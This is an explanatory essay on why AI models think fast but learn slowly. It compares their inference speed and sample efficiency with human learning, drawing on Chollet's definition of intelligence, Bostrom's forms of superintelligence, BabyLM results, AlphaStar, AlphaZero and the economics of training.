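# Fast thinking but slow learning in AI: inference speed and sample efficiency

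## What thinking speed and learning efficiency are

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude write faster than people can read, and a company can run many copies of one model at once. Their learning is much less impressive. During training they took in far more text than a person hears or reads in a lifetime, and most stop learning when their developer releases them.

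Thinking speed is how quickly a trained system produces an answer. Learning efficiency, which researchers call *sample efficiency*, is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. *Wall-clock learning speed* is how much real time the learner needs to reach that level, however many examples it uses. A game-playing program that needs ten million practice games but finishes them overnight has poor sample efficiency and excellent wall-clock learning speed. People who disagree about whether AI "learns fast" are often talking about different quantities.

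### How developers make and run a language model

A language model is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations whose output depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called *weights*, or parameters. The weights store what the model has learned. Before training, they are random and the output is gibberish.

The first and largest stage of training is *pretraining*. Software cuts a huge body of text into *tokens*, units that average about three quarters of an English word. The network takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program works out for each weight whether a small increase or decrease would have made the actual next token more probable, nudges the weight in that direction, then repeats the process on more text. Each nudge does very little, which is one reason pretraining takes so much data. According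 to *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, while a person takes in about 200 million by adulthood.

After pretraining, the model goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and the training program adjusts its weights to make successful behavior more likely. Developers now rely heavily on *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), which is trial and error on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as a math problem with a known solution. One complete attempt is a *rollout*. The same essay describes RLVR as a way to manufacture data: the developer uses computing power to generate many rollouts, a checker picks out the good ones, and the model trains on those much as it trained on internet text. This works only if the model already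 has some chance of producing a right answer. It also takes hundreds to thousands of attempts per task, by the essay's account, whereas a student might work through a textbook problem once or twice.

Then the weights normally stop changing. Running the finished model to produce answers is called *inference*. According to *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, another essay on Patel's site, inference takes up around 30 to 50% of a lab's computing power and currently does little to improve the model. The weights stay fixed for practical reasons. *Prosaic Continual Learning* explains that updating them during use tends to cause *catastrophic forgetting*, the loss of earlier skills when a network trains on something new, or else there is too little useful data for more than a tiny update.

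A model with fixed weights can still adapt to the text it is given. If a user pastes in the rules of an unfamiliar card game, the model can often play by them for the rest of the conversation. This is called *in-context learning*, and its effects last only as long as the session. Researchers are also working on *test-time training*, which temporarily updates some weights using the current problem or document, and on *continual learning*, in which a model keeps improving from experience after release, retaining what it learns without losing earlier skills.

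Suppose someone gives a saxophone manual to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which accepts up to a million tokens at once, or about 1,500 pages. The manual fits easily, and within seconds the model can answer questions about fingering. After a week and fifty conversations, its weights haven't changed. A child who spent that week practicing has probably forgotten most of the manual but plays a little better. The model could keep notes between sessions, but the second Patel-site essay expresses doubt that notes can convey a skill. It compares them to a school where each student tries the saxophone once, writes down what went wrong and hands the page to the next beginner. The example is a bit unfair because a language model can't physically play an instrument, but the same difficulty arises in office work, where employees are useful largely because they know how their particular organization operates.

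### Why running a model is fast

To produce one token, the computer runs the text so far through a fixed sequence of matrix multiplications, in which it multiplies large tables of weights by lists of numbers that represent the text. The result is a probability for each possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the sequence again. Each token takes roughly the same amount of work whether the question is easy or hard, and the weights don't change during the process. Reading is even faster than writing, because the input already exists and the hardware can process many of its tokens at once.

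Artificial Analysis' benchmarking page *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a measured speed of 62.2 output tokens per second, or about 2,800 words a minute, for an Anthropic model released in September 2026. Adults read English at very roughly 240 words a minute and talk at around 150, so the model writes more than ten times as fast as a person reads. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes a faster service, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that runs on chips from the company Cerebras at up to 750 tokens per second, or about 34,000 words a minute.

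People cannot speed up in the same way. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that speech carries about 39 bits of information per second across 17 languages, because languages that are spoken faster carry less information per syllable. People read at 28 to 45 bits per second and understand less of the text when they go faster. These figures cover language and deliberate thought, so a words-per-minute comparison misses much of what the brain does, such as controlling a saxophonist's movements. On one estimate, total human behavioral output may be as low as 10 bits per second, but critics object that this leaves out movement, which people control largely without thinking. The critics argue that movement occupies most of the nervous system's neurons.

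OpenAI's Ultrafast service runs the same model as its standard service, but up to 14 times faster. The speed comes from the hardware, so the model has learned nothing extra and is no better at learning. A developer can therefore greatly increase thinking speed without changing sample efficiency.

Tokens per second also overstate how soon a useful answer arrives, because current models usually write out long reasoning first. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the wait for the first token of the answer is about 3 seconds at the lowest effort setting and 200 seconds at the highest. Some of the model's speed goes into better answers, as its score on the firm's combined benchmark rises from 43 to 57 between those settings, while the average time per task rises from 3 minutes to 19.

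The other advantage is that a trained model can be copied. An operator can load the weights onto as many machines as it can afford, and each machine can handle many conversations at once. However, the same equipment can serve either many users slowly or one user quickly, a trade-off that the research firm SemiAnalysis compares to the choice between a bus and a Ferrari.

### Sample efficiency and what the learner already knows

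The number of examples a learner needs is hard to interpret without knowing where the learner started. If one person reaches conversational Portuguese in 200 hours and another takes 1,000, the first may be faster only because they grew up speaking Spanish. A learner's *prior* is what it brings to a task before seeing any of the task's data, and it may be built in or come from earlier learning. If a language model picks up a card game from one page of rules, the data it used is either that single page or the page plus trillions of tokens of pretraining, depending on whether pretraining is counted.

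In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet addresses this problem by defining a system's intelligence as its skill-acquisition efficiency over a range of tasks, with respect to its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalizing. Skill alone is a poor measure because developers can produce it with unlimited training data or by building the answers in. Chess is the standard example. Nobody is born knowing how to play, so a strong human player must have learned the game with a general ability that is useful for other tasks too, but a chess program can play well without one.

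Each ingredient of the definition has a fairly exact meaning:

- Skill is the average score that the finished program would get on fresh instances of the task.
- Prior knowledge is the share of a solution that the learner already contains before it starts on the task.
- Experience is the relevant information, new to the learner, that it receives along the way. If a quick learner gets everything it needs from ten lessons and a slow one needs a hundred, the quick learner's total stops at ten.
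- Generalization difficulty is how far the simplest program that fits the training examples would have to change in order to pass the test.

Chollet illustrates the last of these with points on a line. The point −0.75 is labeled "false" and 0.15 is labeled "true". The shortest rule that fits both is "true if above zero", but it mislabels the next point, −0.1, which is "true". A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one fits the first two no better, but it labels the new point correctly.

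For each task, the formula multiplies skill by generalization difficulty and divides by the sum of prior knowledge and experience. It then averages over the tasks, giving more weight to the ones people care about. Chollet defines these quantities using the lengths of the shortest possible programs, which no procedure can compute in general, so the formula is more useful for guiding fair comparisons than for taking measurements. A fair comparison tests learners with similar priors on the same tasks, at the same level of skill.

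Applying this to language models requires deciding what the learner is. In Chollet's scheme, the training algorithm is the intelligent system, and the network it outputs is a "frozen" product with skill but no intelligence. On that reading, pretraining counts as experience and current AI looks very inefficient. But one can also treat the released model as the learner, with pretraining as its prior and the session as its experience, and then it can seem to learn quickly. Pretraining still counts against efficiency on the second reading, since prior knowledge and experience are both in the denominator. Even so, much of the dispute over how badly AI learns seems to come from people assuming different starting points for learning.

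Chollet does not present the definition as the only valid one. In 2007, the researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had distilled some 70 definitions into one that equates intelligence with the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. By that standard, the amount of data a system needed doesn't matter as long as it can now do the job. The two definitions lead to different assessments when a system faces a situation that nobody prepared it for.

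### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Chollet leaves speed out of the main formula and lists time, energy and computation as other kinds of efficiency that one could add. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives speed a larger role in *Superintelligence* (2014), which distinguishes three ways an intellect could far exceed a human's.

A speed superintelligence can do what a human mind can do, but much faster. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes Bostrom's main example, a human brain reproduced in software, known as a whole brain emulation. Running at ten thousand times normal speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance across many general domains vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system (EA Forum, *Collective superintelligence*).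 It does best on work that divides into parallel parts. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent" (EA Forum, *Quality superintelligence*). Bostrom explains this form by analogy with the difference between humans and other animals, which is hard to attribute to speed.

The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) objected in a lecture that speed cannot be enough, because very fast calculators have existed for decades and nobody thinks them intelligent. This does not quite answer Bostrom, since a calculator cannot do what a human mind does at any speed, but it does show how much his definition depends on the fast mind being a human one. Bostrom's emulation is a sped-up person, and it would presumably learn as a person does, from a few examples and a bit of practice. Today's language models have much of the speed, and some of the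 collective advantage because they run as many copies, but they do not learn that way.

Even if quality includes learning well from little data, fast thinking can often make up for slow learning, at least commercially. A developer pays for training once and, as *The data black hole at the center of AI* points out, spreads the cost over billions of sessions, so even very wasteful training can be profitable. A fast system may also be able to practice inside a *world model*, a learned simulator of an environment, and so need less real experience. Bostrom's own example suggests a limit. The outside world appears to move in slow motion to a mind running at ten thousand times human speed, and a court verdict or an election result would still take months to arrive. A system that needs a thousand such results to learn what a good lawyer learns from ten gains little from thinking quickly while it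 waits.

There is also an indirect route. Bostrom argued that each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, says the forms have the same "indirect reach" even though they are good at different tasks. According to the Patel-site essay, AI labs are counting on something similar, as they plan to automate AI research first and have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. If that worked, it could contribute to a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems improve AI software in a rapid, self-reinforcing way on a roughly fixed stock of hardware. The plan works only if systems that learn inefficiently can discover how to learn efficiently.

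## How much data people and models learn from

According to published estimates, models learn from about a thousand to a million times as many words as people do. Words are the easiest kind of data to count, but the estimates still vary widely, mostly because they compare different models with people of different ages.

### Words

The usual estimate of how many words children hear comes from Gilkerson and colleagues (2017), who analyzed all-day recordings from the homes of young children. In *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) use that analysis to give a range of 2 to 7 million words a year. Over twelve years, that adds up to 24 to 84 million words, which they round up to 100 million.

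This is a rough number. The recordings stopped at age four, so the figure for a schoolchild is an extrapolation. *The home language environment and early language ability in rural Southwestern China* explains that the counting software picks up only adult speech near the child, not television or other devices. The software also can't count reading. Speech addressed to the child varies by a factor of ten or more across cultures and social groups, although the 100 million also includes speech the child overhears.

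*The data black hole at the center of AI* assumes that adults hear or read 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day for 18 years, that is 210 million words. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser, 2026) equates 10 million words with roughly 13 million tokens, so the total is about 270 million tokens. The essay's own figure is 200 million, which is close enough for this purpose.

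Several AI developers have published the size of their training corpora. Meta used 2 trillion tokens for Llama 2 in 2023, 15 trillion for Llama 3.1 and about 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout, and Alibaba used 36 trillion for Qwen 3. Leading closed labs mostly don't publish their numbers. The essay's range for frontier models, tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, is an estimate. The last row of the table uses 200 trillion as an example from the upper part of that range. Each cell shows how many times more text the model had than the person.

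| Training corpus | Child of 12, low estimate (31M tokens) | Child of 12 or 13, BabyLM figure (130M tokens) | Adult (200M tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (2T) | 64,000 | 15,000 | 10,000 |
| Llama 3.1 (15T) | 480,000 | 115,000 | 75,000 |
| Qwen 3 (36T) | 1.2 million | 277,000 | 180,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout (40T) | 1.3 million | 308,000 | 200,000 |
| Example frontier model (200T) | 6.4 million | 1.5 million | 1 million |

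The larger published training corpora contain somewhere between 75,000 and 300,000 times as much language as an ordinary person learns from. The ratio is as low as ten thousand only for a 2023 model. To reach a million, you have to either guess the size of an undisclosed corpus or use a child who hears unusually little speech.

### What the senses add

Children also see, hear and touch things, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued that this gives them more data than a language model gets. In slides for a 2024 lecture at Harvard, LeCun multiplied 2 million optic nerve fibers by 10 bytes per second and by the 16,000 hours a child spends awake in the first four years. The product is about 1,150 terabytes. A corpus of 10 trillion tokens, at 2 bytes each, is 20 terabytes, so by this count a four-year-old has taken in about 57 times as much.

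LeCun's rate per fiber looks too high. Koch and colleagues (2006) recorded from guinea pig retinas and estimated that a human retina, which has about a million output cells, sends roughly 10 million bits per second to the brain. That is 10 bits per second per fiber, an eighth of LeCun's figure. The two eyes also see mostly the same scene, so the second might add only 20%, for a total of 12 million bits per second. A child is awake for 200 million seconds or so by age 12, which brings the total to 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits.

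Text should also be measured by its information content. English carries about one bit per character, because most letters are easy to guess from the ones before, and a token is about four characters long. A corpus of 40 trillion tokens therefore holds around 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, and the child's visual input is 15 times as large. If we instead count the 16 bits that a computer needs to store each token, the visual input is about 4 times as large as the corpus. Hearing, touch, balance and the sense of where one's limbs are might double the child's total, though that is little more than a guess.

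The model gets 300,000 times as many words as the child, but the child gets 15 times as many bits of data as the model. The second number depends on treating all visual bits as equally useful, which they clearly aren't. At 12 million bits per second, an hour of looking around a familiar bedroom would supply as much information as 10 billion tokens of text.

*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), an essay on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, dismisses raw sensory bitrates for this reason. It notes that attempts to measure the content of a picture usually arrive at the equivalent of a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. If a child takes in one completely new view every second, which is a generous assumption, and each view is worth 250 tokens, the total by age 12 is 50 billion tokens. *The data black hole at the center of AI* gives a similar estimate of tens to hundreds of billions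 for all the senses up to adulthood. Llama 4 Scout's corpus is 800 times as large as the child's 50 billion tokens. Sensory data may therefore account for much of the gap in word counts, but not all of it.

People who lack a sense provide more direct evidence. Someone blind from birth gets none of the visual input in these calculations, yet both essays say that blind and deaf people are about as intelligent as everyone else. The Branwen essay is more guarded, accepting that they do much worse on language tasks but describing their fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, as often normal. Deaf people who rely on signing and reading also take in far less language than the 200 million tokens above, since a child can follow signs only while looking at the signer. Some deafblind people have become highly educated, such as Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing at 19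 months and earned a degree from Radcliffe College.

Neither essay cites studies for these claims, and Keller could see and hear for her first 19 months. A blind child still hears, moves and handles objects, and if the other senses carry as many bits as vision, the child still receives more bits than a text corpus contains. So the evidence doesn't show that people could learn without rich sensory data. But people who never receive the huge amount of visual data seem to manage well, which makes it hard to believe that this data is what makes children efficient.

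### Training a model on a child's share of words

These ratios all compare amounts of data without accounting for differences in skill. A model trained on 40 trillion tokens can answer many questions about patent law and organic chemistry, which very few 12-year-olds can do. The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, avoids this problem by limiting the training data and measuring the resulting skill. Teams train a model on at most 100 million words in the Strict track or 10 million in the Strict-Small track. Ten million words is about what a child hears in the first two to five years.

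The organizers supply a corpus, although teams can now use their own text. In the first edition, 56% of the corpus was transcribed or scripted speech. Movie subtitles were the largest source at 31%, and transcripts of people talking to children made up only 5%, because fewer than 10 million words were available.

The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of sentence pairs that differ in one detail, such as "the keys are on the table" and "the keys is on the table". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Other tests cover everyday knowledge and language understanding (GLUE, for which the model receives extra training on each task). Recent editions also include tests of how closely the model's behavior resembles that of human readers and learners.

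ELC-BERT, by Charpentier and Samuel, won both tracks in 2023. It learns by filling in hidden words, and each of its layers uses a weighted mix of all the earlier layers instead of only the one before it. Trained on 100 million words, it scored 85% on BLiMP, against 84% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which had about 15,000 times as much text. With 10 million words it still scored 80%. The best entry was about three points below people. ELC-BERT also did better than Llama 2 on a test of whether a model given ambiguous examples learns a grammatical rule or a superficial one, such as whether a sentence contains the word "the". Llama 2 scored higher on GLUE, 84 to 78.

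However, ELC-BERT went through its 100 million words more than 450 times, processing at least 45 billion words in total. It went through the smaller corpus more than 2,000 times, for a total of at least 20 billion. A child hears most sentences once, and Warstadt and colleagues acknowledge that hundreds of passes are not a plausible model of how people learn. From 2025, the organizers limited training to about ten passes.

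Progress has been harder since. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that no entry in the 100-million-word track beat the best baselines, which used GPT-BERT, the previous year's winning design. GPT-BERT trains one network both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden ones. The best baseline averaged 63.0 on the language tasks, while the winning entry, a diffusion model that recovers text from a heavily masked version, averaged 58.4. In the smaller track, a model that concentrated on the words it found hardest to predict scored 58.3 and narrowly beat the baselines. Some models matched a 70-billion-parameter Llama on BLiMP, but all of them scored below both Llama and people on GLUE.

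The 2025 organizers also tried to test the models by giving them instructions and examples in a prompt, but found that in-context learning doesn't develop reliably on so little text. They cite Olsson and colleagues (2022), in whose work the internal mechanisms it requires appear only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. That is 20 to 40 times the larger track's budget, or two to four times if repeated passes over the same text count. Some of the ability to learn quickly from a prompt therefore seems to depend on training on far more language than a child hears.

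Results in 2026 are similar. The organizers' baseline, a small GPT-2, scores 65.2% on BLiMP when trained on 10 million words and 74.7% when trained on 100 million. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) raises these scores to 68.8% and 78.2% by letting the model learn how to split words into pieces, instead of fixing the pieces in advance. Gülbahar and colleagues found that with so little text, adding parameters eventually makes a model worse because it memorizes its training text. They instead ran the same block of weights 16 times in a row, which added computation without adding capacity to memorize. Trained on 10 million words, their model beat standard models on all three of their main tests.

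*Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the smaller track's public leaderboard on September 8. An AI research system called Qiushi Engine had designed, run and analyzed the experiments behind the top entry, which used compact rewordings of its source text, among other methods. That entry scored 42.25 overall, and the best entry from anyone else scored 41.80. The leaders scored 67% to 73% on BLiMP, lower than ELC-BERT in 2023, probably in large part because of the limit on repetition, though the tests have also changed since then. On a test of physical common sense, they scored 36 to 41, where guessing gets 37.5. They scored 17 to 29 on a test of keeping track of objects as they move between boxes, which had five options per question in its 2025 version.

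The Branwen essay counts BabyLM among the comparisons in which neural networks learn from small amounts of data roughly as well as people do. This reading is defensible for grammar, at least when models can reread their training data. It doesn't fit the results on physical common sense. Children exposed to the same number of words have plenty of it, presumably because they learned it from handling things rather than from sentences.

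Even the grammar scores may overstate the models' ability. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviews the challenge and related work and finds that models trained on child-sized amounts of data generally remain below people on tests of syntax. It also discusses objections to testing with sentence pairs. A person can tell a sentence is wrong without seeing the corrected version next to it, and the probability a model assigns to a sentence depends heavily on its meaning as well as its grammar.

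### Whether it helps to teach models like children

If children learn efficiently because of the kind of data they get, training models on similar data should help. BabyLM teams have tried this in several ways, with little success.

The most popular approach has been curriculum learning, which presents easy material first. In 2023, 13 of the 31 teams tried it, sorting text by measures such as sentence length, word frequency and grammatical complexity. Most saw no consistent improvement, and one team that tested many kinds of curriculum found few gains. It was the most common approach again in 2025 and again did not produce the best models. Bazin and colleagues report that ordering the data has a substantial effect when the order comes from the model itself, for example from measurements of which examples most influence its predictions. There is little reason to think a child's experience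 arrives in that order.

Children don't follow a neat curriculum. They choose much of what they attend to, and in theory a learner that picks its own examples can need far fewer of them. Branwen doubts that this explains much, because children seem to choose poorly. They watch the same video hundreds of times. Branwen recalls spending weeks as a child making Mario jump into the first pit of a video game just to hear the sound effect.

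Speech directed at children hasn't made much difference either. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) cites experiments in English, French and German in which training on it did not consistently improve grammar. It made up only about 10% of the 2024 winner's training mix, and the 2025 winner of the smaller track's language tasks used none.

Training models on pictures and conversation has also had disappointing results. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that no entry with images outperformed the organizers' baselines. It also reports that no model that learned from a teacher's feedback, such as a larger model's scores for its attempts at finishing a story, outperformed the models in the 100-million-word track. The organizers have now folded both tracks into the main ones, partly because so few teams entered. These results are weak evidence that pictures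 and conversation are useless to children. The 2025 challenge received only one entry with images, and the ready-made image features that the organizers supplied may have held it back. Warstadt and colleagues suggest that current network designs are bad at combining several kinds of input.

### The cost of adding one skill

*The data black hole at the center of AI* argues that a pretrained model needs more teaching than an educated adult to learn its next skill, even if pretraining counts as the model's prior, its equivalent of evolution and childhood. An experienced programmer can pick up a new programming language without a hundred professors, but by the essay's estimate, a lab needs at least hundreds of human experts for each skill it wants to add to a model. These experts produce worked examples, write grading criteria and explain their reasoning step by step.

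Mercor and Surge, two companies that supply this kind of data, have advertised jobs for very specific work, such as specialists to convert old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic securities filings and consultants to draft template market research. The essay puts the industry's revenue at billions of dollars a year. If 300 experts each spent one 40-hour week on a skill such as formatting a document, they would provide 12,000 hours of teaching, or about six years of full-time work. The hours per expert are invented for illustration, but the number of experts is in line with the essay's estimate.

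In addition to being taught, models practice on far more tasks than students do. They make hundreds to thousands of attempts, or rollouts, at each task, which is roughly a hundred to a few thousand times as many as a student makes. This ratio is much smaller than the ratios for pretraining, but it is harder to attribute to a lack of general knowledge, because the model has already acquired that knowledge by this stage.

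Robots show a similar pattern. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours. Companies have collected millions of hours of demonstrations, but according to the essay, that is still too little for robots to do complex, open-ended work by themselves.

These figures measure what labs currently buy, which may be well above what a model needs. A lab selling to thousands of law firms wants its model to handle every firm's version of a filing, while a trainee lawyer has to learn only one. Computing power for extra rollouts may also be cheaper than the research needed to avoid them. The number of experts is therefore better evidence of what a reliable product costs than of the minimum data a model needs to learn the skill.

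## Learning per example and learning per hour

Labs put up with this appetite for examples partly because their models get through examples so quickly. Three quantities determine how long a learner takes:

T = n / (r × k)

T is the wall-clock time, and n is the amount of experience the learner needs, which is small for a sample-efficient learner. The rate r is how much experience one copy of the learner gathers per hour, and k is the number of copies whose experience is used to train the same weights.

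Suppose a person needs 10,000 hours of practice to master a trade. At 40 hours a week, that takes almost five years. A machine that needs a million hours is 100 times less efficient per example. But if 2,000 copies of it practice at five times normal speed and pool what they learn, they finish in 100 hours, or about four days. A person can't be copied and can't practice much faster than events happen.

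The formula gives a best case. Each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. If too many copies practice at once, what they learn mostly overlaps, so doubling k no longer halves T.

### StarCraft

AlphaStar, a program from Google's AI lab DeepMind, plays StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build armies in real time and have to scout for an opponent they mostly can't see. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues explain in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that AlphaStar first learned to predict the actions of fairly good human players in 971,000 recorded games. At about ten minutes each, the games add up to 18.5 years of play. Imitation alone put AlphaStar above 84% of ranked players.

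Twelve agents then practiced against one another, and against saved earlier versions, for 44 days. Three were main agents, one for each of the game's playable races, and the other nine looked for weaknesses. DeepMind used this setup because StarCraft strategies can beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, and an agent that plays only itself may cycle through them forever.

The paper doesn't give the total amount of practice. A LessWrong post disputing the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes's reading of the sample-efficiency gap estimates it at 13,300 years of play. The software training each agent processed about 50,000 steps per second and used all its data twice, which suggests 25,000 new steps per second. Each step covered about 0.37 seconds of the game, so each agent got about 25 years of play per day. Multiplying by twelve agents and 44 days gives the total. The estimate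 looks reasonable next to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), which reports that agents in an earlier version each got up to 200 years of play in 14 days, or about 14 years per day. The later version used twice as many chips per agent.

Each of the twelve agents therefore had about 1,100 years of practice. Each ran 16,000 matches at once, so k was 16,000, and r works out to only about 0.6 hours of play per hour. Each match ran slower than a human game, but the number of matches made up for it. Experience from all the matches went to one central learner, and the programs choosing the moves fetched its updated weights every ten seconds.

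StarCraft II went on sale in 2010, so by 2019 nobody had played it for more than about nine years. A professional who practiced ten hours a day without a day off would have played for 33,000 hours, or just under four years of continuous play. A main agent needed roughly 300 times as much play as that professional but finished in about one seventy-fifth of the calendar time. Counting the whole league raises the first ratio to about 3,500, though the professional's total doesn't include the hours played by practice partners.

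The final agents ranked above 99.8% of active players on the European server, which is Grandmaster level but not necessarily as good as the best professionals. The earlier version beat MaNa, one of the world's strongest players, 5–0, but it could see every visible part of the map at once, while MaNa had to move a camera.

The Register (2019) calculated that renting the 384 specialized chips for the 44 days of practice would have cost an ordinary customer $3.2 million. Spread over 13,300 years of play, that is less than three cents an hour, not counting the ordinary processors that ran the game. Renting twice as many chips for half as long would cost about the same. When a developer can pay to run more copies at once, poor sample efficiency mostly makes learning expensive rather than slow.

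More copies did not make up for a lack of human examples, however. In smaller experiments on a single map, Vinyals and colleagues removed the human games and let the agent learn from scratch. It got a rating of 149, compared with 1,540 for the full method and 418 for the game's own "very easy" computer opponent. These experiments were limited to 10 billion steps, or around a century of play. Human examples made n much smaller because an agent that begins with random clicks almost never stumbles on a working strategy, so it has little success to learn from.

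Shortly before the final test, the game's publisher changed the set of maps. Instead of retraining AlphaStar, DeepMind had it play only on the four maps that remained from the old set. This doesn't show that AlphaStar would have failed on the new maps, but a professional would normally start practicing on them, while AlphaStar's weights were already fixed.

### Chess, Go and language

Board games allow a large r as well as a large k, because a program waits only for its own calculations. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes AlphaZero, which started with only the rules and played itself. It played 44 million chess games in nine hours on 5,000 chips, or about one game every four seconds per chip, whereas a serious game between people can take several hours. After four hours, and perhaps 19 million games,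 it overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion. Once fully trained, it played Stockfish 100 times, winning 28 games and drawing the rest.

Go allows a better comparison with humans. According to *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), the champion Lee Sedol had probably played about 50,000 games in his life. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat him in 2016, learned from 160,000 human games and then from at least 100 million games against itself. AlphaZero surpassed that program after eight hours of training. If its practice games were spread evenly over the run, it had played about 5 million by then, or 100 times Lee's total.

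AlphaZero therefore needed about a twentieth as many games as AlphaGo, and none of them were human games. Some of this efficiency came from extra computation, since it ran 800 simulations before choosing each practice move. The full Go training run took 34 hours, well past the eight-hour mark, and DeepMind's *AlphaZero* gives 13 days for a later version.

Language models have the most extreme ratio. Llama 4 Scout's 40 trillion training tokens equal the language that about 300,000 children encounter growing up. Assuming a training run of this size takes three months, the model processes one childhood's worth of language about every 25 seconds.

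| Learner | Experience | Time | Human comparison | Experience ratio | Speed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar, one main agent | 1,100 years of play | 44 days | Under 4 years of play in 9 calendar years | 300 times as much | 75 times as fast |
| AlphaZero, up to AlphaGo's 2016 level | 5 million Go games | 8 hours | 50,000 games in over 25 years | 100 times as much | 27,000 times as fast |
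| Language model trained on 40 trillion tokens | 300,000 childhoods of language | 3 months (assumed) | 1 childhood in 12 years | 300,000 times as much | 48 times as fast |

The last row compares time spent on language, not equal skill.

### Copying and pooling what a model learns

A large k is possible because digital models can share weights. In pretraining, many machines hold the same weights, and each processes a different part of the corpus. Each machine computes an adjustment to the weights, the system averages the adjustments, and every machine applies the average. The machines' weights therefore stay identical, and each machine benefits from text it never processed.

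*Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (Hinton, 2023) treats the ability to share information as a basic advantage of digital minds over biological ones. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, calls learning in a brain "mortal" because it depends on the quirks of one piece of hardware and is lost when that hardware dies. One person's connection strengths would be useless in another person's head, so a student has to imitate what the teacher says and does, which is slow. Digital computers use much more energy and need precise manufacturing, but any of them can run the same weights. The abstract for Hinton's 2025 talk, on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, puts the advantage in sharing information at "millions of times".

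A rough calculation for AlphaStar gives a similar number. It uses 55 million weights when playing. If each takes 32 bits, a gigabit connection could copy them all in about two seconds. Human speech, at 39 bits per second, would take about 17 months without a break to convey the same number of bits, or 25 million times as long. This exaggerates the difference in how fast useful knowledge can be passed on, because many of those bits matter very little, and a good coach can convey a lot in one sentence to someone who already understands the game.

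Hinton concludes that large-scale digital computation is probably far better at acquiring knowledge than biological computation. This is convincing if he means the total amount a system can learn in a year. But pooling what many copies learn doesn't make any copy learn more from each example. Pooling also works only if the copies are kept closely synchronized, because averaging the weights of two models trained separately usually produces nonsense.

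Copying also makes it worthwhile to train a model on a huge amount of data. *The data black hole at the center of AI* describes a hypothetical person who has to read all the public code on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, before becoming a competent programmer. They would reach retirement age early in their training, and even if they finished, they could work on only one project at a time. A model can read all that code in parallel, and its copies can then work on any number of projects.

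Suppose training a model costs $1 billion and people use it for 10 billion sessions before its developer replaces it. Training then adds ten cents to the cost of each session. A better algorithm that cut the training bill by 90% would save $900 million, or nine cents per session, but the product would be viable without it. This helps explain why labs often buy more data and computing power instead of waiting for a better learning algorithm. The LessWrong post argues that even a permanent 100-fold disadvantage in data efficiency wouldn't prevent rapid automation of jobs, because a second copy of a trained AI worker needs only the computing power to run it.

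The same arithmetic is much less favorable for a skill that few people need. If it costs $1 million to teach a model one company's purchasing system, and the company uses the skill 500 times before the system changes, training costs $2,000 per use. An employee who learns the system in a week is far cheaper. The LessWrong post accepts that people keep an advantage where automation, including data collection, costs more than the wages it saves and the work changes faster than developers can retrain a model.

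Pooling has the same limitation after release. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* gives the example of Cursor Tab, a model in a code editor that suggests edits and learns from which ones programmers accept. It gets more than 400 million requests a day. The model can learn roughly the same thing from all of them, so it can improve even if it learns little from each one. But a single company's habits might appear in only a few hundred of those requests.

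### When events can't be sped up

AlphaStar's developers could increase k by renting more processors, but nobody can increase it for presidential elections. Suppose a campaign manager learned the job from ten elections over 40 years. A learner that needs 300 times as much experience, as AlphaStar did, would need 3,000 elections, or 12,000 years. When r and k are the same for both learners, T is proportional to n, so the machine learns more slowly per hour as well as per example.

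Running more attempts in parallel sometimes helps. An AI system that advises farmers could learn from 6,000 wheat fields in one season, while one farm would need 6,000 years to get through as many harvests. But fields in the same region share weather, so the system would learn very little about drought in a wet year, however many fields it had. It would have to wait for a dry year or use records of old ones. In medicine, a trial that follows patients for two years takes at least two years, even if a thousand copies of a model analyze the results. Testing more drugs at once requires more patients and money, and both are much harder to add than processors.

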